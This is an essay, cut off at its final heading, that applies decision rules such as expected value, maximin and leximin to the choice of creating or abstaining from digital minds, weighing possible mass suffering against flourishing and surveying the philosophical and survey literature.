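# Catastrophe-averse decision rules and the choice to create digital minds

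## The choice between creating digital minds and abstaining

A digital mind is a computer-based system with experiences or interests that matter morally for its own sake. A detailed simulation of a human brain or a successor to today's language models might be one. If such systems can feel, their lives could go well or badly, and because software is easy to copy, there could be an enormous number of those lives. Creating digital minds could therefore turn out extremely well or extremely badly. The alternative is to abstain from creating them, either temporarily or permanently.

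The standard way to evaluate a gamble is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Some decision rules instead give extra weight to bad outcomes. Whether such a rule favours abstaining from creating digital minds depends largely on which rule it is, and on whether a good future that never happens counts as a loss.

Nobody knows whether digital minds are possible. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note in *Digital Minds* that some theories of consciousness rule them out, some allow them, and many leave the question open. The dispute was no closer to being settled in 2026. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, and the philosopher Ned Block's view that it is still indeterminate whether computation, biology or both matter. Even a conscious machine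 need not be *sentient*, a term that *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) reserves for beings whose experiences have a valence, meaning they feel good or bad.

### Why there could be so many of them

Once a digital mind exists, it is a file, and anyone with spare hardware can run another copy, whereas a human takes nine months to make and many years to educate. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that their numbers could grow exponentially or faster until they hit some other limit. Digital minds would also be cheap to keep, since they need no housing, food or medicine. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, add that developing such a system takes vastly more computation than running it, so a company that has paid for the first one stands to profit by selling its services at scale.

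Digital minds might also run faster than human minds. Computer clocks tick millions of times more often than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a million copies would together live a billion subjective years every calendar year.

Hence the size of the figures in this literature. Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, warns that cheap copying could easily leave "trillions or more" suffering. In an expert survey that Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, ran, the median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, all of them together would have as much capacity for being benefited or harmed as a billion humans. (The question told participants to assume that the first one is a machine-learning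 system and arrives by 2040. It is guesswork, by people who mostly took the subject seriously already.)

Creating many copies of a digital mind is a gamble because the copies are alike. Among a billion unrelated people, much of the good and bad luck evens out. But a billion copies of one program share a design, a training history and probably their working conditions, so whatever is wrong for one is likely to be wrong for most, and a single design choice could determine the quality of trillions of lives.

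In a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad, a company builds Emma, an emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, the developers wipe her memory, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and induce stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. Before Emma's general release, her copies undergo about ten billion subjective years of testing, more experience than all living humans have in a year.

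### The case for abstaining

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, made the best-known call to abstain. He proposed a global ban, until 2050, on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons, especially if the increase would be dramatic and irrevocable, as an explosion of artificial suffering could be. He adds that anyone who wants to prevent such an explosion should also want to reduce our ignorance about it, which is nearly total at present because we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies regardless of hardware. Metzinger concludes that the risk is for now "incalculable", and that it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude. Research could lead to the ban's repeal before 2050, or to its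 extension.

His argument depends heavily on the assumption that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. It can count the flourishing that digital minds might enjoy only as one of the "very good reasons". Someone who thinks that trillions of happy lives are a very good reason could accept the first step and still want to build digital minds.

Metzinger also sketches a way to create digital minds that do not suffer. He considers four conditions necessary for suffering: the system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states with negative valence, and be unable to experience those states as mere representations, so that it cannot step back from them. If engineers could block any one of these conditions, the system would not suffer. But he admits that the research needed to find out how may itself produce the first artificial suffering.

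A reply, *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), says the argument is unsound as formulated because it rests on a category error. But the reply presents Metzinger as arguing that conscious artefacts *would* cause an explosion of human-like suffering. He claims only that they risk causing an explosion of suffering, and he stresses that machine suffering might be quite unlike ours.

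Dung, who has similar fears, argues that mistaking a sentient system for an insentient one is worse than the reverse error because it could lead to astronomical suffering. One precautionary response is to treat any system whose sentience is uncertain as able to suffer unless there is strong evidence that it cannot. Dung prefers to discount a system's interests by the probability that it has them, so that at a 50% chance of sentience its suffering counts half. Under this expected-value reasoning, much AI research might still be wrong even when the probabilities are very small, if enough suffering is at stake. However, Dung does not call for a general halt, because getting competing states to agree on one seems infeasible, and instead recommends the best measure that somebody can carry out.

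Bradley and Saad worry about more than suffering. They argue that much of what developers do to make an AI system safe, such as deceiving it or rewriting its goals, would be a grave wrong if the system merited moral consideration. They infer a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and they want development to wait unless and until these ethical problems are resolved. But they concede that never creating such systems may be unrealistic.

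Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, gives a biologist's reason for pessimism in *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*. We can infer other animals' feelings from their behaviour because we share ancestry with them. We share none with a language model, so any pain it felt might have no connection with the words it produces. Elmore adds that a mind picked from all possible minds seems to her much more likely to suffer. This last point is a disagreement about probabilities, and acting on it doesn't require an unusual decision rule.

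### The case for creating

The lives might also be wonderful. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds free of pain and disease, with lasting pleasures and with friendships and achievements beyond human reach. They write that, on many views that value creating good lives, failing to take this opportunity would be an "existential catastrophe", Bostrom's term for an event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* mentions more practical benefits too, since a digital population could grow without eradicating nature and could settle other planets without having to transport bodies.

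A temporary ban would only delay these benefits, but a commenter on Elmore's post thinks it could easily become permanent and forfeit them. The commenter argues that enforcing a long moratorium would require a culture of caution and restriction, and that such attitudes tend to outlast the laws that produced them. A permanent ban would be a terrible loss under classical utilitarianism, which counts every happy life as a gain.

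Elmore replies that it is wrong to create a life of suffering but not wrong to leave a happy life uncreated, a view philosophers call the asymmetry. A stricter view holds that we have duties only to people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom object that this stricter view would leave us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

### What experts thought of a moratorium

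In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people: 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 other academics, including philosophers and cognitive scientists, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. By their description, they asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds from then until 2040 would be good or bad. Participants were to compare it with no moratorium and ignore feasibility and enforcement. The scale ran from 1 (definitely bad) through 4 (unsure or indifferent) to 7 (definitely good).

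Of the 65 who answered, only 8 rated it bad. The median rating was 5 and the mean 5.1. Supporters said that it would give time to prepare and that little would be lost by waiting, because non-conscious AI can supply many benefits in the meantime. Opponents feared that digital minds would arrive later but all at once, on far more hardware, and before any institution had practised dealing with a few of them. The sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge.

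These answers do not show that the respondents were averse to catastrophe. The same group leaned slightly towards thinking that the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall. Someone could think this and still give these answers without putting special weight on bad outcomes, because the question concerned a delay of about fifteen years.

### The gamble in numbers

A small example helps to separate the issues. Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of *states* (ways the world might be), *acts* (options open to the chooser) and *outcomes* (what results from an act in a state). Suppose there are two states and two acts, with these values for the outcomes:

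| | The minds flourish (probability 0.9) | The minds suffer (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Create | +100 | −100 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Creating has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 90 − 10 = +80, and abstaining has an expected value of 0. A chooser who maximises expected value therefore creates digital minds.

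More generally, let B be how much better the best outcome of creating digital minds is than abstaining, and let S be how much worse the worst outcome is than abstaining. If p is the probability of the good state, creating has the higher expected value whenever p × B is greater than (1 − p) × S. If p is 0.9 and B is 100, abstaining has the higher expected value only when S exceeds 900.

The figures, including the 90% chance of flourishing, are stipulated rather than measured, and the survey participants were far from agreeing on odds this favourable. A favourable gamble is a harder test for any rule that still refuses it. The equal magnitudes of 100 suggest that the best digital life could be as good as the worst is bad, which is an open question. It is also an open question whether abstaining secures a 0, since other developers may go ahead.

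Doubt about whether machines can feel lowers the expected value of creating digital minds here but does not make it negative. If there is only an even chance that machines can feel, the expected benefits and harms both halve, and the expected value falls from +80 to +40. A temporary pause is a third option, and it can be better than either creating now or abstaining. If waiting raised the probability of flourishing from 0.9 to 0.95, the expected value of creating would rise from +80 to +90, minus any value lost through the delay.

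Assigning 0 to abstaining assumes that a future without the digital minds is better than one in which they suffer and worse than one in which they flourish. Some philosophers dispute this, arguing that a mind that never exists has no level of well-being, not even a neutral one, to compare with the life it would have had. The usual answer, which the example relies on, is that we can rank whole futures without assigning a welfare level to anyone missing from one of them.

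It also assumes that flourishing counts in favour of creating. On the asymmetry, it does not, so the +100 becomes 0. Creating then yields either 0 or −100, and abstaining is at least as good in every state, whatever one's attitude to risk. On the strict view that we owe something only to those who already exist, the −100 also becomes 0, and only the effects on existing people remain. Catastrophe-averse rules are interesting for someone who holds neither view and grants that the good future would be very good, but still hesitates to create digital minds.

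### Reasons to doubt expected value, and four alternatives

Part of that hesitation may be about the numbers in the table. Someone who thinks extreme suffering matters ten times as much as the matching happiness should replace −100 with −1,000. The expected value of creating is then 90 − 100 = −10, so ordinary expected-value reasoning favours abstaining. Unlike risk aversion, giving more weight to suffering doesn't require rejecting the expected-value rule.

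A hundred independent gambles, each paying +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, have the same expected total as the single gamble, +80. But their total falls below zero only if more than half of them fail, and the chance of that is far less than one in a billion, whereas the single gamble has a one-in-ten chance of −100. Anyone who would happily take the hundred small gambles but refuse the large one cares about something that expected value leaves out. Creating digital minds looks more like the large gamble, because so many lives would depend on a shared design.

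A large enough upside also dominates the expected value, however unlikely it is. If B is 1,000,000 and the chance of flourishing is one in a thousand, creating digital minds has an expected value of about +900, even though it ends in mass suffering 999 times out of 1,000. Dung mentions the reverse case, in which a tiny probability of sufficiently bad suffering dominates the decision, but sets it aside as a general objection to a popular theory. That objection is hard to set aside for digital minds, because the astronomical numbers involved are the reason for the debate.

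The probabilities may also be unavailable. If Metzinger is right that the risk is incalculable, the 0.9 in the table has no basis. Dung concedes that setting a credence in machine sentience can feel like picking a number at random, and proposes that panels of experts deliberate and explain their reasons. Their estimates would be more careful, but they would still be guesses.

Four decision rules give special weight to bad outcomes. Nobody devised them for digital minds, so using them to decide whether to create such minds extends the general theory to a new case.

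- Under *maximin*, the chooser picks the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad.
- Under *minimax regret*, the chooser works out, for each state, how far each act falls short of the best that any available act would have achieved there, and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- Under *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the act's possible outcomes as well as on its probability, so that a cautious chooser can give bad outcomes more than their usual share.
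- Under *lexical priority* for preventing the worst, avoiding extreme suffering outranks promoting happiness so completely that no amount of happiness makes up for any loss on the first count.

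## Whether designed minds could feel bliss as intense as their worst suffering

In the numerical example, the downside S of creating digital minds was equal to the upside B. If S were large enough compared with B, even someone who maximises expected value would abstain.

Three separate disputes bear on these numbers. The first is whether a mind could feel a pleasure as intense as the worst pain it could feel. The second is about moral weight, since someone can grant that two experiences are equally intense and still think the painful one matters more. The third is how likely people would be to bring about each extreme. If the good and bad outcomes contain equally many minds living for equally long, intensity and moral weight together determine S and B, while likelihood belongs in the probability p. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* similarly distinguishes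 the exchange rate of goods for bads that a person endorses from the mix of goods and bads that the person expects.

Suppose the worst suffering is twice as intense as the best bliss, and each unit of suffering matters five times as much as a unit of happiness. With B at 100 and the chance of flourishing still at 90%, the difference in intensity alone makes S 200, and creating has an expected value of 90 − 20 = +70. The difference in weight alone makes S 500 and the expected value +40. Together they make S 1,000 and the expected value −10. So the same worry should not be counted twice, once as intensity and again as weight.

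### Why evolution may have made pain stronger

In animals, the worst pains seem to be more intense than the best pleasures. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, remarks that most of us would not endure torture in exchange for any emotional event of the same length.

Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary explanation for why pain can be more intense than pleasure. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but it can't gain anything comparable that quickly. Starving takes weeks, so no single meal matters much, and a minute of mating produces few surviving offspring on average. If the strength of a feeling matches the effort worth making, natural selection favours pains that are more intense per second than any pleasure. It also favours limits on pleasure. Animals enjoy food less when they aren't hungry, and boredom and tolerance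 weaken any pleasure that lasts too long.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding (2022) is not convinced by the objection that a powerful man with hundreds of children gains more than a dead man loses, because having all those children takes continual effort whereas one death rules out all of them. He also suggests that animals may seek food and mates to quieten a craving, not to gain a positive pleasure. If so, the best possible state is one in which nothing bothers the animal, and no mind, evolved or designed, could feel bliss as intense as the suffering of torture. Anyone who accepts this should set B close to 0, at least for pleasure.

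For those who think pleasure has positive value, designed minds might escape the evolutionary skew. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) points out that a designer need not allocate pleasure to control a reproducing animal's behavior, and could set it to the maximum. He and Bostrom later wrote that engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant.

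This removes a reason to expect asymmetry but does not give a reason to expect symmetry. It also applies only to deliberately designed minds. An emulation such as Emma would presumably inherit the human range of feeling, including any skew. Selection could also produce the skew again. Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, warns that pain could emerge in AI systems whose developers never built it in, if those systems go through selection and pass on changes to their architecture. Vinding adds that if disproportionately intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help artificial minds compete.

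A commenter on Shulman's post suggested a more physical reason for asymmetry. An organism can be broken in far more ways than it can be healthy, so pleasant states may be intrinsically harder to create and maintain than painful ones. One reply was that evolution tied pain to damage, and artificial minds need not copy this arrangement. The commenter answered that a mind that cares about the outside world, and knows the truth about it, can be satisfied only if that world is in good order, which is difficult to achieve. This seems right for happiness that depends on real success, but it doesn't apply to minds that feel bliss whatever happens. People who think that only well-founded happiness is worth much should therefore expect the best outcome to be harder to reach.

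### What people report about their own extremes

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had 97 respondents after discarding likely bots. Each respondent recalled their two most intense pains, estimated how many times more intense the first was than the second, and then did the same for pleasures. The median answer was 2 for both. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy take this as tentative support for the idea that the most intense human feelings are at least a hundred times as strong as the mildest, since six or seven doublings would cover that range.

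The matching medians don't show whether peak pain and peak pleasure are equally intense, because respondents compared pains only with pains and pleasures only with pleasures. Someone whose worst pain was ten times as strong as their greatest pleasure could give these same answers. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave that comparison to a larger survey. They also acknowledge that remembered feelings are hard to quantify, and about a dozen of their respondents scored their second most intense experience above their most intense one.

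The survey is even weaker evidence about digital minds, because every respondent had a human brain and presumably none had felt the worst suffering a human brain can produce. But if the hypothesis is right, the extremes of bliss and agony lie far beyond everyday experience, so everyday intuitions about how they compare are unreliable.

### Whether the mechanisms mirror each other

Another approach, taken by Tomasik, compares ten components of pleasure and pain, including how a mind detects a stimulus, learns from it, remembers it and plans around it. Most work the same way for both, but in opposite directions. For example, pain makes an animal less inclined to repeat an action, while pleasure makes it more inclined, and the thought "make it stop" has a counterpart in "make it continue". Hormones and other bodily effects are less symmetric, but a digital mind might have none. Tomasik concludes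 that the two processes look fairly symmetric in principle, despite some qualitative differences.

But flipping the sign requires knowing where the neutral point is. Tomasik imagines a simple reinforcement learner, a program that learns to act to collect numerical rewards, here between 0 and 1. If the neutral point is 0.5, the best and worst experiences are equally far from it. If it is 0.8, the worst experience is 0.8 below it and the best only 0.2 above, so S is four times B. If the neutral point is 1, the program can never feel anything better than neutral.

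We can't tell from the program's choices which of these is correct, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves those choices unchanged, provided the program can't affect how long it keeps collecting rewards. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about preferences in general, and conclude that comparing their strength across minds requires a further assumption. A mind that could switch itself off might give better evidence, since it would presumably do so when its prospects fell below neutral, unless its training had taught it to keep going.

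Asking the mind would not settle the question either. Tomasik notes that a computer can print "This experience is worth being tortured for" whatever is going on inside it. He thinks a mind could in principle report this truthfully, but only if the report tracked the underlying processes.

### What a unit of bliss would cost

Shulman imagines "hedonium", computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", its counterpart for pain. Let H be the pleasure per joule from hedonium and D the pain per joule from dolorium. The net pleasure in a future with both would be roughly H times the energy used for hedonium, minus D times the energy used for dolorium. By default, Shulman expects H to equal D "by symmetry". In that case, a civilisation would only have to produce moderately more hedonium than dolorium for the total to be positive.

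Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has said what the units are. He compares the question to asking whether a joule produces more fear or more pride. Philosophers sometimes define a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine that maximised noticeable differences might not strike us as especially happy or miserable. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. This view would make the comparison meaningful, but it wouldn't establish how far the dimension extends in each direction.

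Knutsson also distinguishes energy efficiency from intensity. A machine could concentrate its output in one intense experience or spread it over many mild ones, so H could equal D even if pain can reach much higher peaks than pleasure. Hardware optimised for pain might also be easier to build than hardware optimised for pleasure.

Without evidence, "by symmetry" expresses ignorance, which does not justify treating the intensity of the worst suffering (S) and the best bliss (B) as equal. Suppose someone thinks S is equally likely to be ten times B or a tenth of B. If B is fixed at 100, S is either 1,000 or 10, which averages 505. With even odds of flourishing, creating digital minds then has an expected value of 50 − 252.5 = −202.5. But if S is fixed at 100, B averages 505 and the expected value is +202.5. The same ignorance therefore favours abstaining if B is fixed and creating if S is fixed.

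Superhuman capacities don't settle the ratio either. Shulman and Bostrom think that designed minds might feel levels of bliss that human brains cannot produce. They consider whether a feeling that takes up a mind's whole attention is the most intense one possible, and suggest that a larger mind could contain more of it. They recognise that the same is true of misery. The symmetry also holds if well-being consists in getting what one wants. In one of their examples, an engineer could build a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, which is trivially easy to satisfy. It would be just as easy to build one that wanted there to be fewer than fourteen. Such possibilities allow for both better and worse lives, and could leave the ratio unchanged.

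### Whether equal intensities matter equally

Tomasik thinks that suffering has greater moral urgency even if the intensities match. He imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss as intense as the torture. It seems obvious to him that nobody should press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree. (He also holds the stronger view that no amount of bliss can outweigh the most extreme suffering.)

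The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Tomasik quotes, objects that we should measure how bad things are for other beings on their scale, not ours. Tomasik answers that they have no single scale. Someone being tortured might give up all future pleasure to make it stop, and someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. He sees no impartial way to settle the disagreement, and sides with the one in agony. By his own account, then, giving suffering extra weight is his choice, and someone who chose the opposite would not be making a factual mistake.

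Vinding argues that missing happiness is a problem for no one, so failing to create it is like a victimless crime. This argument, a version of the asymmetry that Elmore defends, sets B to 0, whereas Tomasik's urgency multiplies S. Someone who accepts Vinding's argument doesn't need to know how intense bliss could be.

Shulman suspects that intuitions like these are skewed, because we have so little experience of pleasures as intense as hedonium might provide. Vinding replies that most of us haven't experienced the worst suffering either. He adds that evolution has given us a strong urge to keep living, which may bias us towards thinking that life's pleasures make up for its pains. Each side can explain away the other's intuitions, so these explanations do little to settle how to weigh pleasure against suffering.

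In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world that contained extreme happiness, like falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, like torture. On average, participants wanted about 75% happiness, or three to one, before they thought it better for the world to exist than not. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so a second experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). When everyone in the imagined world was at one extreme or the other, participants still wanted 72% of them to be happy, or about 2.6 to 1.

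The figure of 2.6 does not measure the moral weight of suffering, because participants seem to have wanted a comfortable majority to be happy almost regardless of how intense the happiness and suffering were. Other participants considered a world where the happy people were only mildly happy, at +1, and the unhappy ones were at −100. By simple addition, about 99% would have to be happy for the happiness to outweigh the suffering, but the average answer was 82%. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at −1, about 1% would have been enough, but the average answer was 62%.

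The wording of the question also makes a big difference. Stijn Bruers reports in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* that people in later experiments who were asked about adding one person to a world thought adding a happy person was as good as adding a person with equally intense unhappiness was bad. He has only weak confidence in this result because he expects the answers to depend on the options available. But when Tomasik asked 99 people about their own lives, around 45% said that no number of extra happy years would make them accept a minute of extreme suffering, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. The question about adding a person is the closest to the choice to create a digital mind, and it is the one that produced a symmetric answer, but none of these questions can show what a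 designed mind would feel.

### Which extreme people are likelier to create

Even if bliss and agony can be equally intense and matter equally, people might be more likely to create one than the other. Shulman is fairly optimistic because he thinks even weak benevolence would be enough for hedonium to outweigh dolorium. Harris (2021) reports in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* that some commentators consider vast artificial suffering less likely than a utopian outcome, but still worth worrying about.

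However, suffering can happen even if nobody wants it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists ways people might make conscious AI suffer for their own purposes, such as using it to simulate psychiatric illness, forcing it to work without rest, or abusing it for amusement. They might also make it suffer by accident because they didn't realise it was conscious.

Suffering of this sort could be terrible and still fall far short of the maximum possible intensity, which someone would probably have to aim at to reach. Another commenter on Shulman's post suggests that if powerful groups wanted to fill the future with bliss, their rivals could threaten to create agony to extort resources from them. If nobody powerful cared about pleasure or pain, competition would favour those who spent their resources on reproducing, and both extremes would be rare. On this account, the best and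 worst outcomes become more likely together. The table's two states leave out the middling futures, which may be the most likely.

### Minds that cannot suffer

A designer might also try to build conscious minds that can't suffer. If this worked, S would shrink while B remained. Designers could intervene at several points in Metzinger's conditions for suffering, and Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, look for an intervention that leaves the system competent. They start from the possibility that consciousness makes a machine more effective, since otherwise engineers could avoid the problem by building unconscious ones. They would keep the system's model of itself and its sensitivity to bad states, because they think it needs both. They also don't want it to be constantly aware that its experiences are mere representations, because they expect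 this would overload it with useless detail.

A conscious system normally identifies with its self-model, so a bad state feels like *its* bad state. Agarwal and Edelman's preferred solution is for the system to identify instead with the bare awareness that underlies all experience, as some advanced meditators report doing. Bad states would still occur and guide its behaviour, but there would be no self for them to happen to. Engineers would include a component that generates a constant wake-up signal, like one in the human brain, and train the machine to attend to that signal.

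Agarwal and Edelman have two further ideas, drawn from reinforcement learning. In some systems an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" scores the results. If the system's model of itself included the critic, it might recognise its bad feelings as the product of its own goals, and expect them to stop as it made progress. This wouldn't help a system whose goals were unattainable. Alternatively, the self-model could come on only when the system had to learn something or deal with an emergency. They leave open whether any of this would work without making the system less capable.

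Two years later Edelman argued against the meditative solution. He and Agarwal had compared a machine's bad states to breathing, which carries on whether or not one identifies with it. But a suffocating person does not experience breathing as impersonal, and feeling matters most in such a crisis. A learner also has to work out which part of itself caused a failure, and Edelman doubts it will learn much from mistakes it treats as nobody's fault. He concludes that separating consciousness from suffering, without drastically changing the experience or making it less useful, is "extremely difficult and perhaps impossible", and supports Metzinger's moratorium.

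Edelman's objections are about performance. He allows that giving up the self may work in a sheltered environment such as a monastery, so a developer willing to accept a less capable machine could still try it. But he and Agarwal had already observed that more effective technologies tend to displace less effective ones, even when the more effective ones have serious ethical flaws.

Another problem with the meditative solution is that it may eliminate B along with S, because if there is no self for the pains to happen to, there is none for the pleasures either. Someone who thinks that pain is bad whoever has it, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel does, might deny that S has shrunk at all. Switching off the self-model during routine work has a similar drawback, because a machine that is unconscious most of the time can't enjoy that time.

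The philosopher David Pearce's idea of "gradients of bliss" would preserve the upside of creating digital minds. Such a mind would always feel good, and differences between better and worse pleasures would motivate it. Reinforcement learning seems to permit this, since raising every reward by the same amount need not change what a program does. It is unclear whether it would change what the program feels. Agarwal and Edelman cite evolutionary simulations in which positive feelings alone motivated agents less effectively than a mixture of positive and negative ones. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* leaves open whether gradients of bliss are possible, and considers it unlikely that our robot descendants would care enough to implement them.

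A safeguard that usually works would greatly improve the gamble without removing its worst outcome. Suppose a design left the minds at 0 in 99% of the cases in which they would otherwise have suffered, and changed nothing else. In the original table, the chance of mass suffering would fall from 10% to 0.1%, and the expected value of creating would rise from +80 to +89.9. But S would still be 100, because the design might fail.

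## Whether abstaining really has the better worst case

Maximin compares only the worst possible outcome of each act, so cutting the chance of mass suffering from 10% to 0.1% makes no difference to someone who follows it. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in a 1950 book, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In the original example, the worst outcome is −100 for creating digital minds and 0 for abstaining, so maximin favours abstaining.

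Raising the upside from 100 to a million wouldn't change this, because the upside is never the worst outcome. Raising the probability of flourishing from 0.9 to 0.999999 wouldn't change it either, because suffering remains possible unless flourishing is certain. The size of the downside is also irrelevant. If the worst outcome of creating digital minds were −1, only slightly worse than abstaining, maximin would still favour abstaining. Someone who follows the rule therefore doesn't need to settle how the worst agony compares with the best bliss.

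Such extreme caution is controversial. The philosopher John Rawls recommended it only under special conditions, and the economist John Harsanyi thought it led to absurd choices. But even someone who accepts maximin should check whether abstaining is as safe as the example assumed when it assigned abstaining a 0.

### When other developers go ahead

Suppose the chooser is a single company, and a rival may create digital minds whatever the company does. The table then needs a third state. (It can omit the probabilities, because maximin doesn't use them.)

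| | No rival, and the minds would flourish | No rival, and the minds would suffer | A rival creates suffering minds anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | +100 | −100 | −100 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | −100 |

In the third state, the rival meets whatever demand the company leaves unmet, so the same number of minds suffer either way. Both acts now have a worst outcome of −100, so maximin ranks them equally.

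*Leximin*, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, the chooser compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until two differ. From worst to best, the outcomes of creating are −100, −100 and +100, and the outcomes of abstaining are −100, 0 and 0. Abstaining has the better second-worst outcome, so leximin favours it.

The economist Eric Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, discusses a condition that supports leximin here. It requires that adding a state in which every act is equally good or bad should not affect the choice. Leximin meets this condition, but maximin does not. Maskin was writing about decisions in general, but the third state in the table is such a state. If the company can't influence what its rival does, it can ignore the rival, and its original reason to abstain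 applies again.

However, the tie assumes that the company's choice makes no difference in the third state. If its own minds would suffer in addition to the rival's, creating might yield −110 there, and maximin would favour abstaining without a tie-breaker. But if creating minds would draw customers away from a rival that treats its minds worse, abstaining might yield −120 and creating −100, so maximin would favour creating.

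*We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, an essay in favour of a ban, concedes that partial enforcement could hold back the labs with the most ethical concern and leave the least ethical ones to create sentient systems, perhaps in secret. The essay also argues that never developing artificial sentience would avoid the worst risks of astronomical suffering. That may be true, but no company or government can ensure on its own that artificial sentience is never developed, so the argument applies only to humanity acting together or to an actor powerful enough to stop everyone else.

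### What one actor can secure

An actor that abstains alone may still reduce the number of digital minds. Saad, who helped run the expert survey, argues in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban on the creation of digital minds?* (2026) that prevention comes in degrees. A ban might cover only some kinds of digital mind, apply only in some places, last only for a while or work only some of the time. Partial prevention can still do a lot of good, as vaccines can without eliminating a disease.

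Saad also describes measures other than bans. Many of them target "markers", features such as embodiment or continual learning that make a system a stronger candidate for moral consideration. When two research directions look equally good, a company could choose the one likely to produce fewer markers. Governments could tax systems with many markers, or require developers to evaluate and license them.

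Such choices might have lasting effects on other developers, because abandoning a design is expensive once the industry has built hardware and software around it. Developers might also give up little by making them. Saad compares a developer to someone building a skyscraper who must choose between two cements. One sets faster, but this doesn't matter if the builders are waiting for city inspections anyway. Similarly, a feature that is a marker might have technical advantages that make no difference to the finished system.

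If these measures halved the chance that anyone creates suffering minds, they would halve the expected loss. But they would make no difference under maximin, because the worst outcome would still be possible. A measure would matter under maximin only if it guaranteed that the worst outcome would be less bad. For example, a reliable cap on computing hardware might ensure that at most half as many minds could suffer.

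A local ban does not guarantee that fewer digital minds will suffer. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, Saad warns that it may drive developers to other jurisdictions. Penalties for creating systems with markers of morally relevant features could also encourage developers to hide the markers, or to remove them while leaving the features in place. In the worst case, just as many minds would suffer, and regulators could no longer find them.

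If abstaining has the better worst case, someone who follows maximin would never lift a temporary ban on creating digital minds. Saad's *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favours preventing digital minds only until certain conditions hold. These might include reducing the risk of large-scale suffering to a suitably low level, and finding evidence that the minds' lives would be good in expectation. Neither condition would satisfy a follower of maximin, since both leave mass suffering possible.

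A pause that is bound to end in creation can have a worse worst case than creating digital minds now. Opponents of a moratorium in Caviola and Saad's survey expected hardware to grow during the pause. If it does, ten times as many minds might be able to suffer by the end. The worst outcome of pausing would then be −1,000, compared with −100 for creating minds now. Maximin would rank permanent abstention first, immediate creation second and the pause last, even if the pause made suffering much less likely.

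### Minds that nobody meant to create

People might also create digital minds without realising it. Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would be created deliberately or arise as by-products of other work. Some thought consciousness might emerge as a side effect of making systems more intelligent or more capable of acting on their own.

Digital minds may even exist already. The respondents' median estimate was a 4.5% chance that they would exist by 2025, rising to 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. These figures cover only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so the chance that some simpler system feels something should be higher. But Saad reports that even people who work on AI welfare tend to doubt that current systems matter morally for their own sake.

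Under maximin, a 4.5% chance of the worst outcome counts as much as a 50% chance, so abstaining has the better worst case only if it rules that outcome out. If abstaining only means not *trying* to create digital minds, ordinary AI development continues and could produce suffering minds by accident, so −100 is a possible outcome of both acts. To rule that outcome out, people would have to stop any work that might accidentally produce consciousness, which could mean giving up much of AI development.

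A ban could also make things worse for minds that already exist. As *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* points out, a company that suspected it had created a sentient system would have a reason to keep quiet, and might not even improve the system's conditions, because that could amount to a confession.

### Suffering that digital minds might have prevented

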